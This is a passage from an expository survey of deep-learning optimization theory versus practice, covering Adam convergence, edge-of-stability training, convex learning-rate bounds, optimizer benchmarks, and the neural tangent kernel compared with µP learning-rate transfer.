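An explanation came from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules*. Reddi and colleagues fix Adam's settings first and then construct a problem to defeat them. For example, the number of batches in the bad problem for $\beta_2=0.99$ differs from the number for $\beta_2=0.9999$. A practitioner starts with a problem and then tunes the settings. So there are two different claims:

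> For every choice of settings, there is a problem on which Adam fails.

> For every problem, there is a choice of settings with which Adam converges.

Both can be true because each problem can have a value of $\beta_2$ that works without any single value working for every problem. In the example above, raising $\beta_2$ to 0.999 keeps $v_t$ close to its average of 34, so the three moves add up to about 1.4α in the right direction.

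Zhang and colleagues proved a version of the second claim for smooth problems with a fixed number of batches. If $\beta_2$ is above a threshold that depends on the problem, and $\beta_1<\sqrt{\beta_2}$, Adam gets close to a critical point. How close it gets depends on how much the batches' gradients differ there. If the gradients of all batches are zero at the same points, as is plausible for a network that can fit every training example, Adam converges to a critical point. For small $\beta_2$, they found a region of settings in which Adam can diverge to infinity. This region grows with the number of batches and eventually covers all settings, which reproduces the earlier negative result. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026) makes the same argument and calls the two regions "safe" and "danger".

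They also ran Adam with 2,500 combinations of settings on three problems. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the training loss in the bad region was about 1.4 times as high as in the good one. On a convex function built to show the effect, the error was 70 times as high. They advise raising $\beta_2$ when Adam does badly.

The negative theorem was correct, but practitioners were right to keep using Adam. The theorem was still useful because it exposed a false proof and explained why a large $\beta_2$ helps. The positive theorem is also limited, because users can't easily calculate the threshold and a critical point need not be a good solution. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* cites a 2025 proof by Jentzen and Riekert that Adam and SGD can fail with high probability to reach a global minimum, even for shallow networks.

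### Training at the edge of stability

The positive result for Adam still assumes smoothness. For gradient descent, smoothness matters because it determines which step sizes are safe. The simplest case is a one-dimensional bowl $F(x)=\tfrac12Sx^2$ with curvature $S$. Its gradient is $Sx$, so each step gives

$$x_{t+1}=(1-\eta S)\,x_t.$$

This shrinks towards zero if $1-\eta S$ lies between −1 and 1, which requires $S<2/\eta$. With a step size of 0.02, the curvature must therefore be below 100. At a curvature of 90, each step multiplies $x$ by −0.8, so $x$ overshoots zero but still converges to it. At 110, the factor is −1.2, and after 50 steps $x$ is about 9,000 times as large as at the start.

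The curvature of a network's training loss varies with direction in weight space. The largest curvature, called the sharpness, is the top eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. The descent lemma guarantees that gradient descent with step size $\eta$ lowers the loss at every step if the sharpness stays below $2/\eta$. Since gradient descent works on neural networks, researchers naturally guessed that the sharpness stays below this limit.

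Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness during training and found that it does not stay below the limit for stability. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, describe a typical run that trains an image classifier on part of CIFAR-10 with a step size of 0.01. The sharpness rises until it reaches the limit of 200 at around step 2,900. The weights then start to swing back and forth in the sharpest direction, by growing amounts, and the loss goes up. Training ought to diverge at this point, but the sharpness drops below 200, the swings die down, and the cycle starts again. The loss keeps falling over the long run, but not at every step.

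A smaller step size does not restore the assumption, because the sharpness tends to rise to the new, higher limit. In the theorem, $L$ is a property of the loss function and the user chooses $\eta$ based on it, but in practice the sharpness depends on $\eta$.

Later work explained why training does not blow up. Suppose the weights are displaced by $x$ from a central point $\bar w$ along the sharpest direction $u$. The gradient there is approximately

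$$\nabla F(\bar w)+x\,S\,u+\tfrac12x^2\,\nabla S(\bar w),$$

where $S$ is now the sharpness. As the weights swing from side to side, $x$ changes sign, so the middle term averages out. The last term does not, because $x^2$ is positive on both sides. On average, gradient descent therefore also moves towards lower sharpness, and larger swings push it harder. Classical analyses miss this effect because they stop at second derivatives, and the last term involves third ones.

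Cohen and colleagues turned this into a prediction. They replace the jagged path with a smooth one, the central flow, which follows the weights' average position. With one unstable direction it obeys

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\Big[\nabla F(w)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\nabla S(w)\Big],$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the average squared size of the swings. Its value is whatever keeps the sharpness from exceeding $2/\eta$. The researchers derived the flow by informal reasoning, so it comes with no guarantee. Their evidence is that it accurately predicts the smoothed loss curves of gradient descent and of RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, on a range of practical architectures. They analyse only training on full batches, and they do not explain why the sharpness rises in the first place. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, extended central flows to momentum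 methods, including Adam, and again checked them against real training runs.

### Measuring the inequalities inside a proof

A convergence proof's conclusion can hold for a training run even when one of its assumptions is false. The proof uses the assumption only to obtain particular inequalities, and these may hold along the optimizer's path even if the assumption fails elsewhere. *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning* (Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky, 2024) measured such inequalities during training.

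The standard convex proof shows what there is to measure. Let $w^*$ be the target, and expand the squared distance to it after one step:

$$\|w_{t+1}-w^*\|^2=\|w_t-w^*\|^2-2\eta\,\nabla F(w_t)\cdot(w_t-w^*)+\eta^2\|\nabla F(w_t)\|^2.$$

Adding this up over $T$ steps, with gradients no longer than $G$ and a starting distance of $D$, gives

$$\sum_{t}\nabla F(w_t)\cdot(w_t-w^*)\le\frac{D^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta\,G^2T}{2}.$$

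The right-hand side has the same form as Hedge's regret bound, with one term for learning too slowly and one for overreacting. At the best step size it equals $DG\sqrt T$. So far the argument is only algebra and holds whether or not $F$ is convex. Convexity comes in at the last step, which is that

$$\sum_t\big[F(w_t)-F(w^*)\big]\le\sum_{t}\nabla F(w_t)\cdot(w_t-w^*).$$

Together, the two inequalities put the average loss during training within $DG/\sqrt T$ of the loss at $w^*$.

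Tran and colleagues divide the right-hand side of the last inequality by the left and call the result the convexity ratio. For a convex function, it is at least 1. A ratio of 0.5 still guarantees convergence, but the bound is twice as large. If the ratio is negative, the argument fails. They use the final weights of an earlier training run as $w^*$.

They trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the language models BERT and GPT-2 on large collections of text. They ran each task with both SGD with momentum and AdamW, a variant of Adam that shrinks the weights in a separate step. The table shows the results from the 2024 version of the paper.

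| Task | Convexity ratio | Convex argument |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Consistent with convexity for AdamW, above 0.5 for SGD | Holds, with a bound at most twice as large |
| BERT | Between 0.1 and 1 for both | Holds, with a bound up to ten times as large |
| GPT-2 | Negative for both | Fails |
| ResNet-18 on ImageNet | Similar lack of convexity | Fails |

To test smoothness, the researchers checked whether the step just taken still pointed downhill on a fresh batch of data. Proofs based on the descent lemma lead one to expect that it does, on average. In almost every deep-learning experiment, it pointed uphill. The one exception was GPT-2 on the Pile dataset, and that result reversed when they shuffled the data or switched to another dataset.

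The one-dimensional bowl shows how a network can still learn under these conditions. When the curvature exceeds $1/\eta$, each step overshoots the bottom, so going further in the same direction would lead uphill. But the loss still falls with each step as long as the curvature is below $2/\eta$. With a step size of $\eta = 0.02$, steps both overshoot and reduce the loss at curvatures between 50 and 100. The measurements are therefore consistent with an optimizer bouncing between the walls of a narrow valley, as at the edge of stability.

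In the first version of the paper, from July 2024, Tran and colleagues concluded that none of the tested assumptions reliably captures performance. In the October 2025 revision, they still find that smoothness-based analyses fail in most settings, but they now report that the key inequalities of convex analysis often hold, even though the loss as a whole is not convex. The revised conclusion fits the CIFAR-10 and BERT results better and makes the next finding a little less surprising.

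### A convex bound that traces real loss curves

Practitioners rarely keep the learning rate constant. For years, most developers of language models lowered it along a cosine curve over the whole run. A newer schedule, warmup-stable-decay (WSD), raises the rate during a short warmup, holds it constant for most of the run, and then lowers it to zero in a final cooldown. The loss drops suddenly when the cooldown begins. Practitioners found both schedules by experiment.

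Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, compared these loss curves with a bound for SGD on convex functions that Defazio and others had published in 2023. The bound does not require smoothness. Write the learning rate at step $t$ as $\gamma\eta_t$, where the schedule $\eta_t$ gives the shape and the base learning rate γ gives the scale. Then the expected loss at the last step exceeds the loss at the target by at most

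$$\frac{A}{\gamma}+\gamma B,\qquad A=\frac{D^2}{2\sum_t\eta_t}.$$

The first term reflects how far the optimizer still has to travel, and it shrinks as the learning rates add up. The second reflects the disturbance that each step causes. The quantity $B$ grows with the squared size of the gradients and depends on the schedule, with particular weight on the steps near the end. Let $s_k$ be the sum of the schedule's values from step $k$ to the last step, and $q_k$ the sum of their squares. Then

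$$B=\frac{G^2}{2}\left[\frac{q_1}{s_1}+\sum_{k<T}\frac{\eta_k\,q_k}{s_k\,s_{k+1}}\right].$$

The best base learning rate is $\sqrt{A/B}$, which makes the bound $2\sqrt{AB}$.

With a constant learning rate, the bound is $DG/\sqrt T$ multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with the length of the run and is about 3.5 for 50,000 steps. With a cooldown over the last fifth of the run, the factor no longer grows with the length of the run and is about 2.2, so the bound is almost 40% lower. The improvement comes during the cooldown, when the loss also drops in practice.

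The bound's curve over a whole run looks very much like the measured loss curve of a 210-million-parameter language model, including the sudden drop. The bound also predicts that the best base learning rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the run's length, and that the best rate for a cosine schedule is about twice that for wsd. Earlier experiments had found both patterns.

The match between theory and training depends on which theorem is used. Many convergence results bound the lowest loss reached so far, and the curve from such a bound does not resemble a real loss curve. Even in the bound that does match, the sudden drop disappears if the gradients shrink to zero during training. Schaipp and colleagues found the same drop when they numerically computed the worst case over convex functions, so it is not just an artefact of using an upper bound.

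They then used the bound to choose learning rates. $D$ and $G$ are unknown for a real network, but they cancel in the ratio of two learning rates, so the bound can predict that ratio. If a developer has tuned the learning rate for a short run and wants to extend that run, the rate for the additional steps should, according to the bound, be 0.525 times the original when the total length doubles and 0.375 times when it quadruples. The square-root rule alone would give 0.71 and 0.5. The rate has to fall further because the first part of the run has already used the higher rate.

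The researchers tested this on models with 124 and 210 million parameters, extending runs of 50,000 steps to 100,000 and 200,000. Lowering the learning rate for the extension, rather than keeping the old one, reduced the final loss by around 0.01. Matching that loss at the old rate would have taken about 6% more training for the shorter extension and 7.25% more for the longer one. The gain was greater for the larger model.

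In a second test, they used the bound to predict how the best learning rate changes if the cooldown takes up the entire run instead of the last fifth. The predicted factor was about 2, which almost exactly matched a search over learning rates on the 124-million-parameter model. The longer cooldown reduced the final loss from 2.966 to 2.954.

The theorem assumes a convex loss and SGD, but the loss here is not convex and the experiments used Adam or AdamW, so nothing guarantees that the predictions will hold for another model. Schaipp and colleagues say they cannot explain the agreement between the theory and their experiments. The agreement is also hard to reconcile with the negative convexity ratio for GPT-2, although the choice of target may account for part of the difference. Tran and colleagues used the end of an earlier run as the target, whereas the bound holds for any target, including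 a nearby minimum. In *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I*, Bu, Xu and Mao (2026) offer a possible explanation for the agreement. They find that the loss becomes weakly convex (roughly, close to convex) after a short period of training, and that a bound on the last step then predicts the loss.

A convex bound used in this way is a scientific model with a few unknown constants rather than a guarantee, and people should trust it, as they do other models, because its predictions have come true. Benchmarks are therefore still necessary, but a developer can replace part of a learning-rate search with a calculation.

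### Smoothness layer by layer

Smoothness-based theory has also improved by making assumptions closer to what happens in training. Much of this work concerns Muon, a 2024 optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole. Muon adjusts the averaged gradient for the matrix so that the update is equally strong in every direction the gradient covers. A related optimizer, Scion, applies the same idea to all layers.

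The first convergence proofs for these optimizers assumed a single smoothness constant for the whole network. The resulting step sizes were far smaller than the ones that work best. Riabinin, Shulgin and colleagues (2025), in *Gluon*, give each layer $i$ two constants of its own and let the curvature grow with the gradient:

$$\|\nabla_iF(X)-\nabla_iF(Y)\|\le\big(L^0_i+L^1_i\,\|\nabla_iF(X)\|\big)\,\|X_i-Y_i\|.$$

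They checked this on a small language model, NanoGPT, and on an image classifier. The inequality held approximately throughout training. The constants differed widely between layers, and $L^0_i$ was close to zero everywhere.

The last result helps explain why a fixed step length works for Muon. If the gradient in a layer has size $g$, a step of length $s$ lowers the loss by about $sg$, and curvature adds back at most $(L^0_i+L^1_ig)s^2/2$. The best length is therefore $g/(L^0_i+L^1_ig)$. When $L^0_i$ is near zero, this is about $1/L^1_i$, however large the gradient is. The step sizes from the theory nearly matched those that Scion's developers had found by tuning. Riabinin and colleagues had to estimate the constants from a training run, so their conclusion that theory can replace trial and error goes a little too far.

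Theory and practice also differ because Muon only approximates the adjustment to each matrix, to save time. Shulgin analysed this approximate version in *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) and found that a cruder approximation requires a smaller step size. Developers should therefore tune the two together, and experiments on NanoGPT confirmed this.

Theory is much less successful at predicting which optimizer is better. In *Understanding Polyak's Momentum in Deep Learning May Require Rethinking Non-Convex Optimization*, Kim and Yun compared worst cases for SGD, Muon and a method that uses only the signs of the gradients, each with and without momentum (the averaging of past gradients). Under the usual smooth, non-convex theory, the lower bound on the average gradient with momentum can exceed the upper bound without it, even when both versions use their best constant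 step size. Someone who chose by these worst cases would drop momentum, although it often speeds up training.

Zhang (2022) writes in *Optimization Theory and Machine Learning Practice* that the theoretical questions look settled because the upper and lower bounds already match for most standard settings, yet the theory has hardly produced algorithms faster than the ones practitioners found.

### Optimizer benchmarks and fair tuning

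The choice between optimizers is therefore left to experiments, which have their own problems. *2026 ICML Tutorial* (2026), a set of slides from a machine-learning conference, describes most attempts to improve on Adam as failures, although a huge number of published methods work in their inventors' own papers. In a 2020 benchmark cited there, newer optimizers did not consistently beat Adam. According to the slides, reviewers rejected the AdamW paper three times. The final review said that earlier versions had lacked theoretical justification, but that so many groups had since validated the method that the improvement was well established.

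Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, examined claims that new optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. An optimizer that is twice as fast reaches the same loss in half as many steps. They carefully tuned each of ten optimizers and compared them on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times the amount of training data usually considered optimal for a model's size.

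Much of the advantage claimed for AdamW's rivals came from weak baselines. Many earlier papers used a standard AdamW recipe whose learning rate was too low for small models. Tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with about 100 million parameters, matching the largest speed-up claimed for any rival. Giving every optimizer the same settings is also unfair, because the best settings for one may be poor for another.

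With proper tuning, the fastest optimizers were those that treat each weight matrix as a whole, as Muon does. AdamW needed about 1.4 times as many training steps as they did for models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as many for models with 1.2 billion. A benchmark on small models alone would have greatly overstated the benefit for large ones. Comparing optimizers partway through training was also misleading, because their ranking could change as the learning rate fell.

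Schaipp and colleagues used a convex bound to decide how much to cut the learning rate, and the cut helped about as much as 6% to 7% more training would, though on smaller models. If a benchmark used this better schedule for a new optimizer and the old one for AdamW, the new optimizer could appear to have a gain of that size even if it was no better than AdamW.

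## Infinite-width limits: one idealization that misled and one that helped

Convergence theory largely ignores how a network is built and treats its training loss like any other function to minimize. Another body of theory starts from the architecture and assumes that the hidden layers are infinitely wide, meaning that each has infinitely many units. This is false for every network anyone has trained. In a mid-sized version of the language model GPT-3, for example, the width was 4,096 units. Two theories make this assumption. The neural tangent kernel turned out to be a poor guide to real networks in important respects, but the maximal update parameterization led to a rule for setting learning rates that many developers use.

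### Why a limit can simplify a network

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares infinite width to the ideal gas law, $PV=nRT$. Physicists derive the law for infinitely many particles, but it accurately describes finite amounts of real gas. They don't need to track every molecule, because pressure is an average over so many that their individual fluctuations cancel. For $N$ independent molecules the relative fluctuation is about $1/\sqrt N$, which for a litre of air is less than one part in ten billion.

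A hidden unit likewise adds up signals from all $n$ units in the layer before it. If the weights are random and independent, the sum follows a bell curve when $n$ is large, and theorists can work with that curve instead of millions of separate weights. At a width of 4,096, however, $1/\sqrt n$ is about 1.6%, so a network is much further from its limit than a litre of air is. The limit also depends on how the weights and learning rates are scaled as the layers get wider, and the two theories scale them differently.

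### The linearized network and its kernel

Let $f(x;w)$ be the network's output for input $x$, and let $w_0$ be its random initial weights. If training moves the weights only a little, a first-order approximation is enough:

$$f(x;w)\approx f(x;w_0)+\nabla f(x;w_0)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

The gradient is with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is the linearized network, which is linear in the weights but can still be a complicated function of $x$.

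Now train it by gradient descent on half the sum of squared errors. One step changes the weights by $-\eta\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)\,\nabla f(x_i;w_0)$. Substituting this into the linearized network shows that the output for any input $x$ changes by

$$-\eta\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big),\qquad K(x,x')=\nabla f(x;w_0)\cdot\nabla f(x';w_0).$$

$K$ is the neural tangent kernel. $K(x,x')$ measures how much a step that corrects the prediction for $x'$ also shifts the prediction for $x$. If $K(x,x_i)$ is large and positive, a step that corrects a low prediction for $x_i$ also raises the prediction for $x$.

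The errors can now be calculated without tracking the weights. If $r_t$ lists the errors on the training examples after $t$ steps, then $r_{t+1}=(I-\eta K)\,r_t$, so the part of the error along an eigenvector of $K$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta\lambda$ per step. After 50 steps with a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.01, about 0.5% of that part is left if the eigenvalue is 10, and 95% is left if it is 0.1. The network therefore learns some patterns in the data long before others.

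For an ordinary network this is only an approximation, since $K$ depends on the random initial weights and changes as the weights move. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that in their infinite-width limit the kernel becomes a deterministic function that can be calculated from the architecture, and that it stays constant throughout training. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved that at learning rates below a threshold, the network stays within a distance of order $1/\sqrt n$ of its linearized version.

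In the limit, the theory predicts the whole course of training. If no eigenvalue of $K$ on the training data is zero, the training error goes to zero, which is far more than the usual non-convex theorems offer, since those promise only a critical point. Jacot and colleagues proved that this condition holds for inputs of equal length and most common activation functions. The fully trained network's prediction for a new input, averaged over random initializations, is

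$$K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\,y,$$

where $X$ and $y$ are the training inputs and their answers. Nobody has to train a network to compute it. Lee and colleagues also reported excellent agreement between finite networks and their linearized versions, including a practical image classifier.

### Features that barely move

A network with one hidden layer and a single number as input shows what the limit leaves out. Suppose

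$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^n v_i\,\phi(u_i x),$$

where $\phi$ is the activation function and the weights $u_i$ and $v_i$ start as random numbers of ordinary size. The hidden units' outputs, $\phi(u_i x)$, are the network's features. The gradient with respect to $u_i$ contains the factor $v_i/\sqrt n$, so one step changes $u_i$, and with it the feature, by roughly $1/\sqrt n$. At a width of 10,000 that is about 1%, and in the limit it is nothing.

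The output still changes by an amount of order 1. Each $u_i$ moves in the direction that pushes the output toward its target, so the $n$ contributions, each of size $1/\sqrt n\times1/\sqrt n=1/n$, all have the same sign and add up. The network fits the data by making tiny coordinated changes to features that remain essentially random. Researchers call this the lazy regime.

This is a serious omission, because much of deep learning's success comes from features that adapt to the data. A developer may pretrain a network on a large dataset and then reuse its hidden layers for a different task. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, proved that in the kernel limit such pretraining is no better than random initialization. They illustrated this with Word2Vec, a method that learns a vector for each word from the words around it. Ordinary training tends to separate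 the names of American cities from those of states, but in the kernel limit the vectors were essentially random.

### The kernel against real networks

The theorem shows that features freeze in the limit, but not how much this lowers accuracy at realistic widths. The effect depends on the architecture. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, 2020), a large comparison, found that kernel methods did better than finite fully connected networks but worse than finite convolutional networks, the kind people used for images. Large learning rates and weight decay, both common in practice, broke the correspondence between finite and infinite networks.

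Comparing accuracy at one dataset size can mislead, since the ranking may reverse with more data. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, therefore measured how quickly error falls as the training set grows. The task was to tell dogs from horses in synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10. They scaled the weights as the theorem requires, so a wide enough network would agree with the kernel. In each case the error fell roughly as a power of the number of examples. The last column is calculated from the measured exponents.

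| Model | Exponent | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.307 | about 10 times |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | about 26 times |
| Kernel of the finite network at initialization | 0.185 | about 42 times |

The kernel therefore greatly overestimates how much data a real network needs, and the overestimate grows as the target error falls. Cutting the error to a quarter takes about 90 times as much data for the network and 670 times as much for the infinite kernel. Changing the learning rate moderately, dropping momentum or training on full batches did not remove the network's advantage.

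Vyas and colleagues also widened the network while holding the training set fixed. Its error fell at first, then rose towards the kernel's error. The error rose more on a second task, which used house numbers, 1,000 training examples and widths up to 4,096. The theorem therefore holds for very wide networks, but they perform worse than somewhat narrower ones. The equivalence requires a width much larger than the number of training examples, and nearly all practical networks are much narrower than that.

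The kernel may better describe fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a trained model whose features are already good. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that language models are close to the linearized regime during fine-tuning.

### Dividing the output by the width

The features freeze because of the factor $1/\sqrt n$ in front of the sum. If we replace it with $1/n$ and make the learning rate proportional to $n$, the features move during training. The gradient with respect to $u_i$ then contains $v_i/n$, and multiplying it by a learning rate of order $n$ changes every feature by an amount of order 1, however wide the layer is.

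| In the infinite-width limit | Output divided by $\sqrt n$ | Output divided by $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output before training | Random, of ordinary size | Zero |
| Change in the output per step | Ordinary size | Ordinary size |
| Change in each feature per step | Zero | Ordinary size |
| Tangent kernel | Constant | Changes during training |

Yang and Hu extended this to deeper networks. They considered every way of scaling the layers' weights, their initial values and the learning rate by powers of the width. Some of these choices make the network unstable, and others prevent training from changing its output. They proved that each of the rest either learns features in the limit or follows a fixed kernel, but not both. The default scaling in common software is stable only if the learning rate shrinks in inverse proportion to the width, and it then follows a fixed kernel.

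Within this family they singled out the maximal update parameterization, or µP, under which every layer changes as much as it can without diverging. With one hidden layer, it is equivalent to dividing by $n$. They computed its limit exactly for Word2Vec and for recognizing handwritten characters from a few examples. On both tasks the infinitely wide network did better than the kernel and finite networks, and the finite networks approached it as they got wider. Under the kernel scaling, by contrast, Vyas and colleagues saw very wide networks get worse.

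### Learning rates for wider layers

µP became useful because it specifies how to change the learning rate when a layer gets wider. For Adam the argument is short. Adam gives each weight a step of about the same size, α, whatever the size of its gradient. A hidden unit computes a sum $\sum_j W_j h_j$ over $n$ inputs. The initial weights are random, so their contributions partly cancel. The updates are not random, because the gradient for $W_j$ is proportional to $h_j$, and the changes tend to push the sum in the same direction. Together they change it by about

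$$\sum_{j=1}^n \alpha\,|h_j|\;\approx\;\alpha\,n\times(\text{typical size of } h_j).$$

To keep this change the same as $n$ grows, the learning rate α has to be proportional to $1/n$. Going from a width of 256 to 4,096 multiplies $n$ by 16, so a learning rate of 0.004 becomes 0.00025.

The rule does not apply to every layer. A language model's embedding layer looks up a vector for each token and does not sum over the width, so its learning rate should stay the same. The full set of changes for this example follows.

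| Layer | Variance of initial weights | Adam learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Hidden | Divided by 16 | Divided by 16 |
| Output | Divided by 256 | Divided by 16 |

µP also changes how attention scores scale with the size of the vectors that go into them. Without rules of this kind, a developer who uses one learning rate for the whole network has a dilemma. A high rate makes the hidden layers of a wide model unstable, and a low one leaves its embeddings almost untrained.

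### Tuning a small model to train a large one

If µP keeps the size of each layer's changes constant, the best learning rate might stay constant too, apart from the factors µP prescribes. A developer could then tune a small model and copy its settings to a large one. Greg Yang and others proposed this in *Tensor Programs V* (2022) and called it µTransfer.

Their largest test used a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. They searched for good settings on a model of width 256 with about 40 million parameters, 168 times fewer. The search took 7% as much compute as training the large model once. With those settings, the large model outperformed the published model of the same size and was comparable to one twice as large.

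That comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage. The researchers retrained the original model as a baseline but mistakenly gave it a different type of attention. They also had to train their own model at higher numerical precision because it kept diverging otherwise. Either difference may account for part of the gap in validation loss, 1.98 against 2.03. The test does show that settings from the small model trained the large one well, without any search at full size.

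A smaller experiment on German-to-English translation was better controlled. The same computing budget was enough to try 5 settings on the full model or 64 on a model a quarter as wide. Over repeated searches, the median score for overlap with human translations was 35.00 with direct tuning and 35.33 with µTransfer. Copying settings from the small model without µP made training diverge. This also happened with BERT-large, which has 350 million parameters, whereas µTransfer from a 13-million-parameter model gave it a lower test loss than the published settings did.

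The theory does not fully explain these results. A theorem about infinite width implies that two sufficiently wide networks behave alike, but if the small model already behaved like the large one, training the large one would be pointless. Transfer is useful only if the best learning rate stabilizes at a modest width while the loss keeps improving, and *Tensor Programs V* did not explain why this happens.

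Developers adopted the method anyway. Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM and Falcon-H1 are among the openly documented language models that used some version of it.

### Is µP the reason that transfer works?

The calculation for Adam assumes that the updates to a unit's weights all push its output in the same direction. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) measured this alignment in LLaMA-type language models during training. The assumption held only briefly, at the start of training.

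Batch size is a large part of the reason. If a batch contains one example, the update to a unit's weights is a multiple of that example's input, so the alignment is perfect. With $B$ examples in the batch, the other examples' updates also change the unit's output for that example. If the examples are unrelated, this interference is about $\sqrt{B/n}$ times as large as the example's own effect, where $n$ is the number of inputs to the layer. Kosson and colleagues used batches of about a million tokens and layers with at most 6,144 inputs, which makes the interference about 13 times as large as the example's own effect. An infinitely wide layer would have no interference. In real training, the assumption holds for a while because the examples start out closely related.

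Once alignment has fallen, wide and narrow layers respond about equally to the same relative change in their weights. Dividing the learning rate by 16 then makes the wide model's updates smaller than necessary, but weight decay can undo this. AdamW shrinks every weight by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. This shrinkage eventually balances the growth from the updates, and the size of an update relative to the weights settles at a level proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. If a developer divides η by 16 and leaves λ alone, the relative updates in the wide model end up a quarter as large. If the developer also multiplies λ by 16, $\eta\lambda$ is unchanged and the effect of µP's reduction gradually disappears.

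In models with up to a billion parameters, the best learning rate transferred well with the second option and poorly with the first. Several earlier groups had found the same. Wang and Aitchison had explained it by treating the trained weights as a moving average of past updates, which should reach equally far back in models of every size, but they did not justify this formally. Kosson and colleagues conclude that µP mostly works as an extra warmup, keeping the wide model's updates small at first and then letting them grow. They could often get good transfer without µP's scaling by raising the learning rate exponentially at the start, but this took some tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. Stretching an ordinary linear warmup over half the run did not work.

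In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) concluded instead that µP's advantage over a standard scaling comes mainly from the embedding layer's learning rate. The standard scaling divides the learning rate of every layer by the width. It differs from µP in four respects, and they trained models with all 16 combinations, at widths from 128 to 2,048. Under the standard scaling, training was often unstable, and a fitted formula predicted the loss with about three times as much error as under µP. Giving the embedding layer its full learning rate removed nearly all of the difference, while the other three changes contributed little or had mixed effects.

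They also found that the most stable variants transferred well without any weight decay, and that weight decay could not fix an unstable one. This suggests that weight decay is not the whole explanation. The two studies are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest, because they varied different things. Kosson and colleagues left the embedding layer's rate alone throughout and asked whether hidden layers need a lower rate, while Kalra and Barkeshli lowered the hidden layers' rate throughout and asked what else µP adds. Their evidence comes from one dataset and one run per configuration, so the smaller effects are uncertain.

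Both studies undermine the derivation of µP but not its use as a recipe. Kalra and Barkeshli point to another gap in the derivation, which holds the number of training steps fixed as the width goes to infinity. Developers usually train larger models on more data, so the number of steps grows roughly with the square of the width. In that setting, the two researchers found that weight decay made transfer less robust, and nobody yet knows how best to scale it.

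### Changes other than width

Tests from 2026 suggest that µP is reliable for changes in width and much less reliable for other changes. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (2026) studies training with noise added to the gradients so that the fitted model reveals little about any individual in the data. The best learning rate drifted with width under standard scaling but stayed nearly constant under µP, although the original theory did not consider such noise.

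Transferring a learning rate across depth is harder than across width. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) tuned a learning rate on small CIFAR images with a 12-layer network of width 128, then applied it to ImageNet classifiers. It worked well for three wider networks of similar depth but failed for a substantially deeper one. Even the successes went beyond what µP's inventors had promised, because the dataset had changed too.

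The best learning rate also depends on the length of training. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports experiments on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. µP carried the peak learning rate across widths, but longer runs needed a lower one. The researchers fitted a cube-root rule, under which a run eight times as long needs half the learning rate. The convex theory of learning-rate schedules predicts a square-root rule, which would divide the learning rate by about 2.8 for the same increase in length.

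Both theories assume infinitely wide networks, so that false assumption cannot explain why they fared so differently. The kernel limit removes feature learning, which practical networks depend on, while µP's limit keeps it. This difference can be proved mathematically, but only experiments could show whether it mattered in practice, since the kernel outperformed actual finite-width networks when they were fully connected. No one could have predicted from the proof that the alignment behind µP's learning rates would break down early in training and that the rates would transfer anyway. A developer who wants to rely on µP for a deeper model or a longer run still has to train several small models first to check that the best learning rate stays the same, which takes far less compute than a search at full size.

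## Invariant learning: a method with a theorem against a plain baseline

Convergence theorems and width limits concern training on a single source of data. Many models are used on data from other sources, such as a hospital that contributed nothing to the training set. Conformal prediction can correct for such a shift if the user knows how the inputs have changed, but often nobody does. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method for this situation and a theorem about when it works. In other experiments that compared it with ordinary training on a range of datasets, the method had no overall advantage. Researchers still disagree about how much can be inferred from this result about the idea behind the method.

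### Learning from several environments

The 2019 paper uses the example of a classifier that tells cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can do well on the training data by using the background. It then fails on a cow on a beach. The background is a spurious feature, meaning that its relation to the label holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere.

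If all the photographs come from one source, nothing in the data distinguishes the background from the animal's shape. Suppose instead that they come from two countries, with 80% of cows standing on grass in one and 90% in the other. The link between grass and cows then varies by country, while the link between shape and cows stays the same. Researchers call each such source an environment. They usually pool and shuffle their data before training, which discards the record of which environment each photograph came from.

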